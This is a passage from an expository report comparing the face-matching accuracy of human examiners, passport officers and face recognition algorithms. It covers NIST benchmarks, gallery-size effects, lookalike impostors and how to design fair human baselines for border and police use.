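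Combining people's judgments improved accuracy more reliably than belonging to either group of experts. Nineteen forensic laboratories also took the 2018 proficiency test, each submitting a joint decision by a team of about three people. They reached an AUC of 0.974. Towler and colleagues got similar results when they averaged the independent answers of two or three experts, which suggests that much of the laboratories' advantage came from pooling judgments. If courts rely on laboratories' decisions, the laboratory is the right baseline, and software that only equals a single examiner falls short of it.

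### Time, image quality and fatigue

Examiners' training can fail to help when they have too little time. In another of the tests that Towler and colleagues used, viewers saw 84 pairs for two seconds each and then saw the same pairs again for 30 seconds. Examiners were no better than students at two seconds but did better than them at 30. Super-recognizers were already ahead at two seconds. Those in Dunn and colleagues' study had an AUC of 0.88 after two seconds and 0.94 after 30, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the pairs a second time. Examiners usually compare faces feature by feature, which takes time. They spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs of the proficiency test, or 26 minutes per pair, which is far longer than an airport could give each traveller. Super-recognizers spent about three minutes per pair.

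Image quality affects everyone's accuracy. Bobak and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell by about 15% when the photographs were taken months apart instead of on the same day. According to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, degraded images also increase errors. *Face masks and fake masks* cites experiments in which people made more errors when the face had glasses or sunglasses in one of the two pictures.

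*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which accuracy on different-person pairs fell considerably over a single long session, and also under time pressure. At a border, this means that tired or hurried viewers let more impostors through, which is the most serious error they can make there.

### When impostors are rare

Most laboratory tests use equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, but hardly any travellers at a real border use somebody else's passport. People tend to overlook things that seldom turn up, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*, the psychologist Megan Papesh writes that the effect, which is well known in baggage screening, is far stronger when people match unfamiliar faces.

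Papesh and Stephen Goldinger showed volunteers more than 200 pairs of pictures, each with a recent photograph and a student ID picture up to seven years old. For some volunteers, half of the pairs were mismatches, and for others only 10% were. When mismatches were frequent, volunteers missed about 20% of them according to Medical Xpress (2014), or 25% according to Mueller and colleagues. When mismatches were rare, volunteers missed nearly 50%, according to Mueller and colleagues.

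People who rarely meet an impostor come to expect the next traveller to be genuine, and they put differences between face and photograph down to age or a new haircut. They therefore need stronger evidence before they say "different", which is similar to changing the threshold in software. In *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020), 91 students judged 140 pairs, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. When mismatches were rarer, the students accepted more impostors but rejected fewer genuine holders. Their ability to tell matches from mismatches hardly changed.

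The effect was worse in two further experiments with photographs taken at least six months or a year apart. Telling people whether they had been right made it worse still, perhaps because the feedback reminded them how rare mismatches were. Feedback is one of the few kinds of training that White and colleagues consider promising, so an agency that tries it should test the results with impostors as rare as they are in practice. Papesh and Goldinger had already tried warning people after mistakes and letting them reconsider, but the effect remained.

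Weatherford and colleagues' 2021 paper reports three experiments with more than 2,200 people, including several hundred who said they checked IDs at work as police officers, border officers, security guards, bouncers or bartenders. These professionals showed the same pattern as the other participants, and their type of job made no consistent difference. The researchers recruited them through an online panel and relied on their own accounts of their work, so a test at a real checkpoint would be stronger evidence.

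Several experiments have found that people become more inclined to answer "same" when mismatches are rare. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper, notes two studies in which the frequency of mismatches made no significant difference to performance, though one of the two also found this shift toward "same". An agency should expect the shift until a test of its own staff shows otherwise.

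The low-prevalence effect can reverse a comparison between people and software. Officers may become more lenient when impostors are rare, but an algorithm with a fixed threshold does not. Suppose a gate accepts 20% of impostors. It would do worse than the Sydney officers, who accepted 14% in a test where about half of the photographs were fraudulent. If rarity doubled the officers' miss rate, as it roughly did for Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers, they would accept 28% at the airport, and the gate would do better. The officers would probably also turn away fewer honest travellers than in the test, so the comparison of false rejections could shift in their favour.

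### Sampling staff for a baseline

Choosing staff at random from the rota, as in the planned test at the gate, brings in new recruits and the night shift, whereas volunteers are likely to be unusual. The super-recognizers studied by Towler and colleagues and by Bobak and colleagues volunteered because they thought they were good at recognizing faces. Of the laypeople in the 2026 interlaboratory study, including those who judged hands or clothing instead of faces, 89% were graduates and about three-quarters had studied or trained in forensic science. They may therefore set a higher baseline than the general public would.

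For a given number of judgments, testing more people is better than testing each person for longer. Suppose that officers accept 14% of impostors on average, and that their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 60 officers each judge ten mismatches, the estimate of the average will usually be within about 4 points of the truth. If six officers each judge 100 mismatches, they also make 600 judgments, but the margin grows to about 11 points because those six may happen to be unusually good or bad.

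Judging an individual officer takes many more mismatches per person. After 13 mismatches, the standard error on a false match rate of 14% is nearly 10 points, and after 100 it is about 3.5 points. If only 10% of the pairs are mismatches, each officer must judge 1,000 pairs to see 100 mismatches. An agency could avoid needing so many pairs by running two tests. The first would use few mismatches to estimate the whole group's error rates under realistic conditions. The second would use equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs to identify the strongest and weakest officers.

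The photographs need sampling too. In Mueller and colleagues' trial, the share of correct answers ranged from 23% to 97% depending on the pair, so a test with only 20 pairs could be hard or easy by chance. The agency should use many pairs from its own work, so that the cameras, the age of the photographs and the mix of travellers are the same. The different-person pairs should include convincing lookalikes, since real impostors can choose the passport of someone who resembles them. The software has to judge the same pairs as the people. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (2026) cautions that studies of human examiners and benchmarks of algorithms may differ substantially in design and operating conditions, so it is unsafe to compare a figure from one with a figure from the other.

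Finally, the agency should publish the spread of scores along with the average. Suppose 45 of the 60 officers accept 5% of impostors and the other 15 accept 41%, for an average of 14%. Software that accepts 10% would beat the average but do worse than three-quarters of the officers. The agency could reach 5% without any software by moving the 15 weakest officers to other duties, provided the remaining 45 could handle the queue.

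## Reading the error rates of face recognition algorithms

Most published error rates for face recognition software come from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, an ongoing test that developers worldwide can enter for free. These rates look much lower than human error rates. Before comparing them with its officers' scores, an agency has to know which photographs and threshold NIST used, and whether the algorithm made one comparison or searched millions of faces.

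### How the evaluation works

Developers give NIST finished software without revealing how it works. NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers never see, so they cannot tune their algorithms to the test images. NIST publishes the results and updates its tables as new algorithms arrive.

NIST compares algorithms at the same false match rate rather than the same threshold, because each developer scores similarity on its own scale. For each algorithm, it finds the threshold at which a fixed share of different-person comparisons, often one in a million, come out as matches. It then applies that threshold to same-person pairs and reports the false non-match rate (FNMR).

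Very low error rates take a lot of data to measure. To be 95% confident that an algorithm's FMR is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million independent comparisons without a false match. Each passport officer in the live Sydney test saw only about 13 mismatched photographs. Nobody knows how many honest travellers an officer would turn away if allowed only one false match in a million, and it is doubtful that a person could meet that standard at all.

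The evaluation has no pass mark, so even the worst algorithm in the tables can be labelled "tested by NIST". Grother describes NIST's benchmarks as measures of absolute and relative performance, not as certification or a way of choosing a supplier. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of NIST slides, describes the entries as prototypes, so a buyer should ask whether the product on sale contains the algorithm that NIST tested.

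### A one-to-one result from 2026

In a 2026 edition of the one-to-one tables, an algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08% of same-person pairs of border-crossing photographs with the FMR fixed at one in a million. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that this was the 112th-best result on those images, out of more than 350 algorithms in the evaluation. The leaders, including one from the American company ROC in fifth place, therefore missed a smaller share. NIST rates its border images as medium quality because of problems with head position, cropping and exposure.

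Iris ID's algorithm had an FNMR less than a fifth of the Sydney passport officers' 6%, at an FMR of one in a million compared with their 14%. The comparison favors the software because the Sydney researchers deliberately chose lookalikes, whereas NIST's guidance is to measure the FMR on pairs of people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, who need not otherwise look alike. A gate's FMR will be higher than one in a million against impostors who carry a lookalike's passport, and measuring how much higher requires a test with lookalikes.

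### From one comparison to a whole search

The earlier formula for searches, FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, works because the software has to reject all N strangers in the gallery to avoid a false positive. It correctly rejects each one with probability 1 − FMR, so it rejects all of them with probability (1 − FMR)^N if the comparisons are independent.

When N × FMR is far below 1, the result is close to N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large gives about ten times as many false positives. The table uses an FMR of one in a million.

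| Photographs in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,800 | 0.0018 | 0.18% |
| 18,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 19 million | 19 | Over 99.999% |

The last row describes a database about as large as the British police's custody database. To bring the FPIR down to 0.1%, the police would need an FMR of about one in 19 billion. They could get closer to that by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more of the people who are in the database.

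If the same formula applied to the ordinary viewers tested by Bobak and colleagues, their FPIR would also rise, from 35% with ten faces to about 99% with a hundred.

The formula's weakest assumption is that comparisons are independent. A police gallery may hold several photographs of the same person, and if one of them falsely matches, the others probably will too. The average number of false matches per search is still N × FMR, but they are concentrated in fewer searches.

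NIST warns that the model is wrong altogether for some algorithms. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores from the gallery. Others avoid making N comparisons by arranging the templates beforehand in an index or graph that lets the software find similar faces quickly. For some algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST therefore recommends testing searches separately, and the 19 false matches do not predict how many the British police's software would produce.

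### Fixed lists and thresholds

Whether reviewers see these strangers depends on how the agency sets up the search. If the software reports only scores above a high threshold, most searches for people who aren't in the database return nothing. If it always returns a fixed number of candidates, each of those searches produces a full list of strangers, however good the algorithm is.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches in which 400 of the suspects are in the gallery, and the software always ranks those 400 among its top eight candidates. With a fixed list of eight, reviewers would see 7,600 wrong faces, eight for each of the 600 absent suspects and seven for each suspect who is present. With a threshold that holds the FPIR at 0.1%, the software would return a stranger in fewer than one of the 600 searches for absent suspects, on average. However, police would miss some of the 400 suspects in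 the gallery because their scores would fall below the threshold.

NIST publishes separate tables for searches that return a fixed list of candidates and searches that apply a threshold. It considers the fixed list appropriate for investigations after a crime, where people review the candidates, and the threshold appropriate for tasks such as boarding an aircraft, where staff seldom step in. A high score in the fixed-list tables can easily mislead. In March 2025, software from Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared poor webcam pictures with 1.6 million good mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. This result, the 11th best, covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. Because there was no threshold, a search for anyone else would also have put somebody in first place.

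A result reported at a threshold gives a buyer both the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Software from the Japanese company NEC had a TPIR of 99.85% at an FPIR of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The 99.93% result came from a different algorithm, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of using a threshold.

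The best software has probably improved on both. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against a gallery of 12 million people. It also said its errors in searches with visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

Some police searches fall between the two types. Grother illustrates this with a search in the style of Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. With the threshold at 45, the software returns nothing. The investigator can then lower it to 42, which produces two leads, scoring 43.1 and 42.8. An FPIR measured at 45 does not apply to the second attempt. If investigators can keep lowering the threshold until a face appears, the search is in effect a fixed-list search again, and its records should include the threshold that produced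 each lead.

### Why results differ outside the benchmark

According to Grother, face search will succeed every time if the agency uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and any problems with its quality are limited. Police and border agencies often cannot meet all of these conditions.

Benchmark images can be cleaner than those captured in real use. NIST (2021) found profile views, tattoos of faces, and faces on T-shirts among the images in its search test, and dealing with them reduced every algorithm's miss rate. Cameras in shops and streets will keep producing such images. NIST also acknowledges that its collections do not include every kind of poor image, and critics have faulted its tests for this.

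Pose matters less than it used to. The face should still ideally be turned or tipped by no more than 5 degrees and tilted sideways by no more than 8. But when Grother put a 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it in 2026, a full-profile photograph returned it in first place with a high score. A search with another photograph didn't return the portrait among the top 50 candidates, and with a third, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. The demonstration used only one person's photographs, so it can't supply an error rate.

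A bad image can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a picture of someone else, and finds that turning the head sideways raises both the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR). A threshold that gives one false match in a million on passport photographs may therefore give many more when the same threshold is used on stills from a security camera.

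Ageing mainly causes misses. In a NIST test with a gallery of 1.6 million people, Clearview AI's February 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Some other algorithms did much better, and people aged 30 to 60 were the easiest to recognise. A police force whose suspects are mostly young men with old custody photographs is likely to get a lower true positive identification rate (TPIR) than one measured on middle-aged travellers.

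Leaving out twins can instead make software look better than it is. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, so an ordinary test on pairs of strangers will almost never compare a twin with their sibling, but a national database will contain many such pairs. Grother thinks people may still be better than software at telling twins and siblings apart if the images are good enough. Twins and siblings also account for some of the high similarity scores between different people in NIST's gallery of 12 million mugshots. Other high scores come from clerical errors that put one person on file under two names. The algorithm is right in those cases but the benchmark counts a false match, so at very strict thresholds the benchmark can make software look slightly worse than it is.

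The age of the software can matter more than any of this. Recent algorithms give the two pictures of John Lennon a similarity score that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of strangers would reach. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pictures. About one in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high on NEC's algorithm, and almost half would on Cogent's. An agency that quotes this year's NIST results for a system it bought in 2014 is giving the accuracy of different software. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that include regular updates.

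### A test in the street

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) comes much closer to working conditions. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and extras and others from police cadets. Most walked past the cameras ten times, which gave almost 4,000 chances to recognise them.

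The laboratory ran Corsight's software on the recordings twice. For the first run, the watchlist contained the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police custody images, and the laboratory counted how often the software identified each volunteer. For the second, it removed the volunteers' photographs, so any alert on a volunteer was false.

| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts observed, 180,000 images | Calculated rate, 18,000 images | Calculated rate, 1,800 images |
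| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The laboratory uses the threshold of 55 for its main results because some police deployments have used it. At that setting, the software recognised the volunteers 89% of the time. It would give about four false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and probably none with 1,800, on a day when 24,000 people passed the cameras, as happened on Oxford Street on 7 July 2022.

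Those false alert rates are extrapolations. The National Physical Laboratory observed seven false alerts with a watchlist of 180,000 images, or about 1 in 570. It divided this rate by ten and by a hundred for the smaller watchlists, assuming that false positives rise in proportion to the size of the list. NIST says some algorithms do not follow this pattern. If Corsight's software were one whose FPIR stays constant, the rate with 18,000 images would still be about 1 in 570, which is worse than the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. A run with a shorter watchlist could check the assumption directly, but it would need far more walks to produce enough false alerts to count.

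There were also only seven alerts, and they involved just three people. The laboratory estimates a standard error of 0.13 percentage points on the rate of 0.17%, so the results are consistent with a true rate more than twice as high.

The TPIR is more reliable, but the conditions favoured the software in some ways. The laboratory photographed the volunteers on the same day as their walks, so they had not aged between the two. The weather was bright, and the organisers asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. But several volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses. Even with the same software and threshold, the TPIR ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, so a single test day would not have been enough. This spread was slightly wider than the one between demographic groups.

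### One false alert in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert from almost half a million faces during its six-month pilot in Croydon. At the rates calculated for Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, that many faces would have produced about 80 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000, or about eight with a watchlist of 1,800.

The Croydon result is very good for the people who walked past, but it does not show that the police had more accurate software. A higher threshold or a shorter watchlist would also have reduced the number of false alerts, and the headline figure is given without the threshold or the watchlist size. One false alert is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no more than one false alert in 470,000 faces. Many of those faces probably belonged to the same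 shoppers and commuters passing repeatedly. Since false alerts can cluster on a few people, as they did in the Corsight test, repeat passes provide less evidence than the same number of different people would.

The figure also excludes wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. At a threshold of 63, Corsight's software gave no false alerts but missed the volunteers 17% of the time.

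## Putting people and algorithms on the same test

Published error rates for people and for algorithms mostly come from different photographs, so we can't use them to tell which is more accurate. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, avoided this problem by giving the same 20 pairs of faces to 184 people and four algorithms.

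### The 2018 comparison

Three of the five groups of people specialized in faces: 57 forensic facial examiners, 30 facial reviewers and 13 super-recognizers. The other two were 53 fingerprint examiners, who had forensic training but no expertise in faces, and 31 undergraduates, who represented the general public.

Twelve of the pairs showed the same person and eight showed two different people. Examiners and reviewers had three months and worked in their own laboratories with their usual methods. Super-recognizers and fingerprint examiners also had three months and could use image software on their computers. The students took the test in a single session without such tools.

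Everyone answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (the observations strongly support "different people") to +3 (they strongly support "same person"). Phillips and colleagues calculated an AUC for each person from these ratings and for each algorithm from its similarity scores, so nobody had to choose a threshold.

| Group | People tested | Median AUC | Share who beat the students' 95th percentile |
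| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | About 5%, by definition |

The four algorithms were neural networks from 2015 to 2017. The 2015 algorithm had an AUC of 0.68, level with the median student, and the 2016 algorithm had 0.76, level with the median fingerprint examiner. The two 2017 algorithms reached 0.85 and 0.96, the latter a little above the median facial examiner. Three of the paper's authors were co-inventors on a patent covering parts of the 2017 algorithms. The researchers checked that none of the algorithms had trained on images from the collection used for the test.

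The groups overlapped substantially. Each specialist group had at least one member who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member who made no errors. The differences between the three specialist groups were not statistically significant. The best algorithm did better than 73% of the specialists, but 35% of the examiners did better than the algorithm. In 2018 a vendor could have used these results to claim parity with forensic examiners, and a defence lawyer could have challenged the claim by citing the 35%.

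The mistake that matters most in court is giving the top rating for "same person" to a pair of different people. Examiners did this in about four of 456 judgments (0.9%, with a confidence interval reaching up to 2.2%). But all 456 judgments were of the same eight pairs, and more examiners might have been wrong about eight other pairs. Super-recognizers made this mistake about as often as examiners did, although in the European proficiency test of the same year only super-recognizers made it. The 13 super-recognizers in this study made only 104 of these judgments, too few to tell whether the two groups differ.

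### What averaging added

Forensic laboratories often have several examiners look at the same pair. To find out how much this could help, Phillips and colleagues drew people at random from a group, averaged their ratings for each pair, and calculated an AUC from the averages. They repeated the draw 100 times for each number of people.

Averaging the judgments of four examiners or three super-recognizers raised the median AUC to 1.0. Ten reviewers reached 0.98 and ten fingerprint examiners 0.97. Averaging therefore removes some errors, but ten untrained students together still reached only 0.88, less than one typical examiner's score.

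Super-recognizers gained the most, from 0.83 alone to 0.98 in pairs. Hahn and colleagues found low agreement among these super-recognizers, which may explain the gain, since only mistakes that people do not share cancel out.

Combining a person with an algorithm can also improve accuracy. The researchers converted each algorithm's scores to the human scale and averaged them with one examiner's ratings. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than combining two examiners. The 2016 algorithm was far less accurate than a typical examiner, yet adding it to one examiner helped as much as adding a second examiner. Adding the 2015 algorithm did not help. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms have different strengths and weaknesses, so each can make up for some of the other's mistakes.

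A computer did this averaging afterwards, and no examiner saw an algorithm's score before answering. In a police force's usual arrangement, the operator sees the score and may be influenced by it, so the result does not show how well that arrangement works.

### How much twenty pairs can show

Twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs make 96 combinations. The best algorithm's AUC of 0.96 means that it put about 92 of them in the right order, and the median examiner's 0.93 means about 89, a difference of three. A single different-person pair that scored above four same-person pairs would account for all of the algorithm's errors. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.96 on so few pairs has a standard error of about 0.04, which is more than the gap between the algorithm and the median examiner. The study supports the claim that the best algorithm of 2017 was in the examiners'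 range, but not the claim that it was better than they were.

The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. Phillips and colleagues started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people and looked for very hard pairs.

1. They used three leading algorithms from 2006 to sort pairs by difficulty. From the harder ones, they kept those that had most often fooled the best-performing quarter of students in earlier experiments.
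2. They made a second pool from pairs on which the 2006 algorithms had failed completely, scoring the same-person pairs lower than the different-person pairs.
3. They ranked both pools by how difficult forensic examiners had found the pairs when they had only 30 seconds for each.

This probably handicapped people more than the new algorithms. Students and examiners had already struggled with these pairs, but nobody had selected pairs that a 2017 neural network got wrong. If the researchers had screened with the 2017 algorithms, those algorithms would have scored lower. In the extreme case of the second pool, the 2006 algorithms would have an AUC of 0, so a person who guessed would beat them. Results on "hard pairs" therefore depend on which people or algorithms were used to select the pairs.

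In other ways the photographs were easy. They were taken with a good camera, roughly from the front, and all within one academic year. The results do not cover a ten-year-old passport photo or a still from a shop's camera, and Phillips and colleagues recommend further tests with low-quality images, video, other viewpoints and more diverse faces.

The gap between the students' 0.68 and the face examiners' 0.93 reflects the examiners' three months and tools as well as their skill. Fingerprint examiners are a better comparison because they had the same three months, and their 0.76 suggests that time and forensic habits explain only part of the face examiners' lead. A border agency could not use any of these scores to predict how many impostors would get through, because an AUC does not set a decision threshold.

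### How far algorithms have moved since

The test soon became too easy for the best software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, ran the algorithms in NIST's evaluation on the same 20 pairs, and some separated all the same-person pairs from all the different-person pairs. Some others failed only because they could not produce a template from one of the images, for example when they did not find the face. The researchers warn that the results could change substantially with a larger or different set of pairs.

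The best algorithm in the 2018 study did only slightly better than the median examiner. In 2026 Grother presented the study's chart under a heading that put algorithms far ahead of humans. The chart alone does not support that claim, which rests on progress since the study. Grother illustrates this progress with nine years of falling error rates from one American developer, Rank One Computing. The remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children's faces and injuries.

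*Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026), a University of Notre Dame article about a study with 4,000 participants, reports a more modest claim. Ahmed Abbasi, one of the researchers, said that the best AI is now as good as the best human experts. The article is mostly about how much people and algorithms agree on which faces look similar. People with more natural ability agreed with the algorithms more often, but this doesn't show that either was accurate, because a person and an algorithm can both mistake two strangers for the same man.

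Grother lists three tasks at which people may still do better than algorithms: recognising people they know well, telling twins and siblings apart in good images, and ruling someone out because of a small feature, such as a mark visible in only one of the two images. The last is plausible because one real difference is enough to exclude a suspect, however similar the rest of the face is. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, also note that a human examiner can use ear shape and facial marks, which face recognition systems do not normally analyse. Grother's slides give no error rates for these tasks. An agency that wants to rely on people for them should test its own staff first, especially on twins, since ordinary viewers find even unrelated lookalikes very hard to tell apart. Rathgeb and colleagues cite a 2011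 study in which 50 people judging lookalikes did little better than guessing, as did the algorithms of the time.

### Lookalikes and strangers

A common mistake is to compare people's error rate on lookalikes with software's error rate on strangers. Like White and colleagues in the Sydney passport study, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lookalikes that the researchers had picked out with face recognition software.

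Benchmarks of algorithms usually work differently. NIST (2017) described a test with roughly ten billion comparisons between visa photographs of different people, paired without regard to sex or age. Many of the "impostors" would therefore have been men using women's documents, or teenagers using pensioners'. NIST calls such comparisons "zero effort". NIST's *FRTE Demographics* matches people by sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test harder but still does not select for resemblance.

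Rathgeb and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They collected 400 pairs of unrelated lookalikes from the web, half of them men and half women. They then ran a commercial face recognition system on these pairs, on pairs of images of the same person, and on more than 3.6 million random pairs of different people.

| Threshold setting (FMR on random pairs) | Lookalike pairs accepted | Same-person pairs rejected |
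| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 52.4% | 0.00% |
| 0.1% | 29.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 17.2% | 0.17% |

The system accepted lookalikes about 300 times as often as random strangers at the middle setting and about 1,700 times as often at the strictest, so an agency could not correct a benchmark figure with a fixed multiplier. Making the threshold stricter cut false matches between strangers a hundredfold but those between lookalikes only threefold. If the pattern continued to an FMR of one in a million, which is well beyond the data, the system would still accept about 6% of lookalikes.

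The rates also depend on how alike the lookalikes are. On a second collection, mostly of celebrities and people resembling them, the same system accepted 6.9% at the strictest setting. Most impostors probably cannot find a match as close as the pairs people post online, and newer software may do better. But *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a set of notes on Grother's talk, lists lookalikes among the cases where face recognition still fails.

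Software can also get better at detecting lookalikes if developers train it to. Rathgeb and colleagues built a second program to distinguish lookalikes from genuine matches. When they set it to miss 5% of lookalikes, it wrongly flagged 0.45% of same-person pairs.

Random pairs are the right test for some uses. People who walk past a police camera have not chosen to resemble anyone on the watchlist, so a large random sample of passers-by will contain about the right number of accidental lookalikes. Random pairs are the wrong test when someone picks the face that the system will compare with his own.

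### Ten thousand travellers

Suppose 10,000 travellers arrive at a border and 100 of them are using somebody else's passport. Officers with the Sydney passport officers' error rates, 14% for false matches and 6% for false non-matches, would admit 14 impostors and turn away 594 of the 9,900 honest travellers.

Suppose a vendor does the same calculation with Iris ID's benchmark figures, an FMR of one in a million and an FNMR of 1.08%. The gate would turn away 107 honest travellers and admit 0.0001 impostors, or one impostor every 10,000 such days. The officers would seem to let in 140,000 times as many impostors as the gate.

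The gate's figure for honest travellers is a reasonable estimate if the border's photographs resemble NIST's. The figure for impostors would be right only if impostors picked passports at random. Rathgeb and colleagues' test of one system shows how far off the impostor figure could be.

| Rates used | Impostors admitted, of 100 | Honest travellers turned away, of 9,900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney officers, with mild lookalikes | 14 | 594 |
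| Iris ID's algorithm, benchmark rates | 0.0001 | 107 |
| 2022 commercial system, random pairs at 0.01% | 0.01 | 17 |
| The same system and threshold, close lookalikes | 17 | 17 |

The last two rows describe the same software at the same setting. Only the impostors differ, and the number admitted rises from 0.01 to 17.

The first and last rows also don't show that the officers are better at stopping impostors. Lookalikes from the web probably resemble each other much more closely than those in the officers' test, and the officers would probably miss more impostors if only one traveller in a hundred were an impostor. The table doesn't show whether officers or software would do better on the same faces.

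Not every impostor will find a lookalike. Suppose 20 of the 100 do, and the other 80 carry the passports of random strangers. The 2022 system would admit 20 × 17.2%, or 3.4, of the first group and 80 × 0.01%, or 0.008, of the second. Nearly all the impostors admitted would be lookalikes, so the benchmark FMR hardly affects the total. The agency therefore needs to know how many impostors resemble the passport's owner, and how closely. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* describes such impostors as a documented security concern but says nobody knows the scale of the problem. An agency should therefore calculate the result for several plausible shares of lookalikes and publish them all.

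### Running a fair test

Poor comparisons with people are common elsewhere in AI. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They concluded that the baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between human and model performance, even though claims of "super-human" performance are frequent in that field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites their paper for one typical fault, reporting that a model scores above the human average without clearly defining how expert those humans were.

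Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. For a passport gate, those three stages could be divided into eight steps, the first four of which cover the design.

1. Along with the baseline and the errors that count, name the smallest difference that would change the decision to buy.
2. Give people and software the same images from the agency's own work, and don't select pairs because one side has already failed on them.
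3. Report lookalikes separately from random strangers. The gate's own software should not choose the lookalikes, since it would pick exactly the pairs that it finds hardest. People could choose half of them and a different algorithm the other half.
4. Set the threshold using other images. For a matched comparison, set it so that the software rejects the same share of honest travellers as the officers do, and then compare the impostors admitted. Run the test again at the threshold the gate will really use.

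The next two concern the test itself.

5. Give the officers the time, tools and share of impostors that they would have at the desk. Show them the photographs on realistic identity documents too, since these reduce people's accuracy, according to studies cited in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*.
6. Decide beforehand how to count cases without an answer. If the software cannot find a face, the gate stays shut, which for an honest traveller is a false rejection. An officer who says "not sure" and calls a colleague has also caused a delay.

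The last two concern the results.

7. Publish the margin of error for the officers and for the software, along with the spread of the officers' scores.
8. Publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

The seventh step often decides whether there is a result at all. In the earlier example, 60 officers each judge ten mismatches and accept 14% on average, with a margin of about 4 points. Suppose these are 600 different lookalike pairs and the software accepts 10% of them. Software gives the same answer every time, so its margin comes only from the choice of pairs and is a little over 2 points. Given both margins, the true gap could be anywhere from slightly in the officers' favour to about 8 points in the software's. With 120 officers and 1,200 pairs, the range would be roughly 1 to 7 points in the software's favour, and the agency could say with some confidence that the software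 stopped more lookalikes.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* supplies most of the list for the eighth step. It was written with advice from 23 experts for benchmarks of what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons, and its authors expect it to extend easily to other subjects. A developer should report the details of the human baseline, the number of test items, an example item, the exact version of the model and the number of runs. It should also state what result would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered that condition before the test. For the gate, the developer would add the threshold and the source of the lookalikes.

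The standard covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Phillips and colleagues describe their participants, time limits, tools and algorithms in detail, and they publish all the image pairs. Readers can therefore see that the students worked under different conditions and that there were only 20 pairs, but detailed reporting doesn't make a test with 20 pairs as informative as one with 600.

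## Comparing errors for each demographic group

A fair test of officers and software can still mislead if it gives only one overall error rate for each, because both make more mistakes with faces from some demographic groups than from others.

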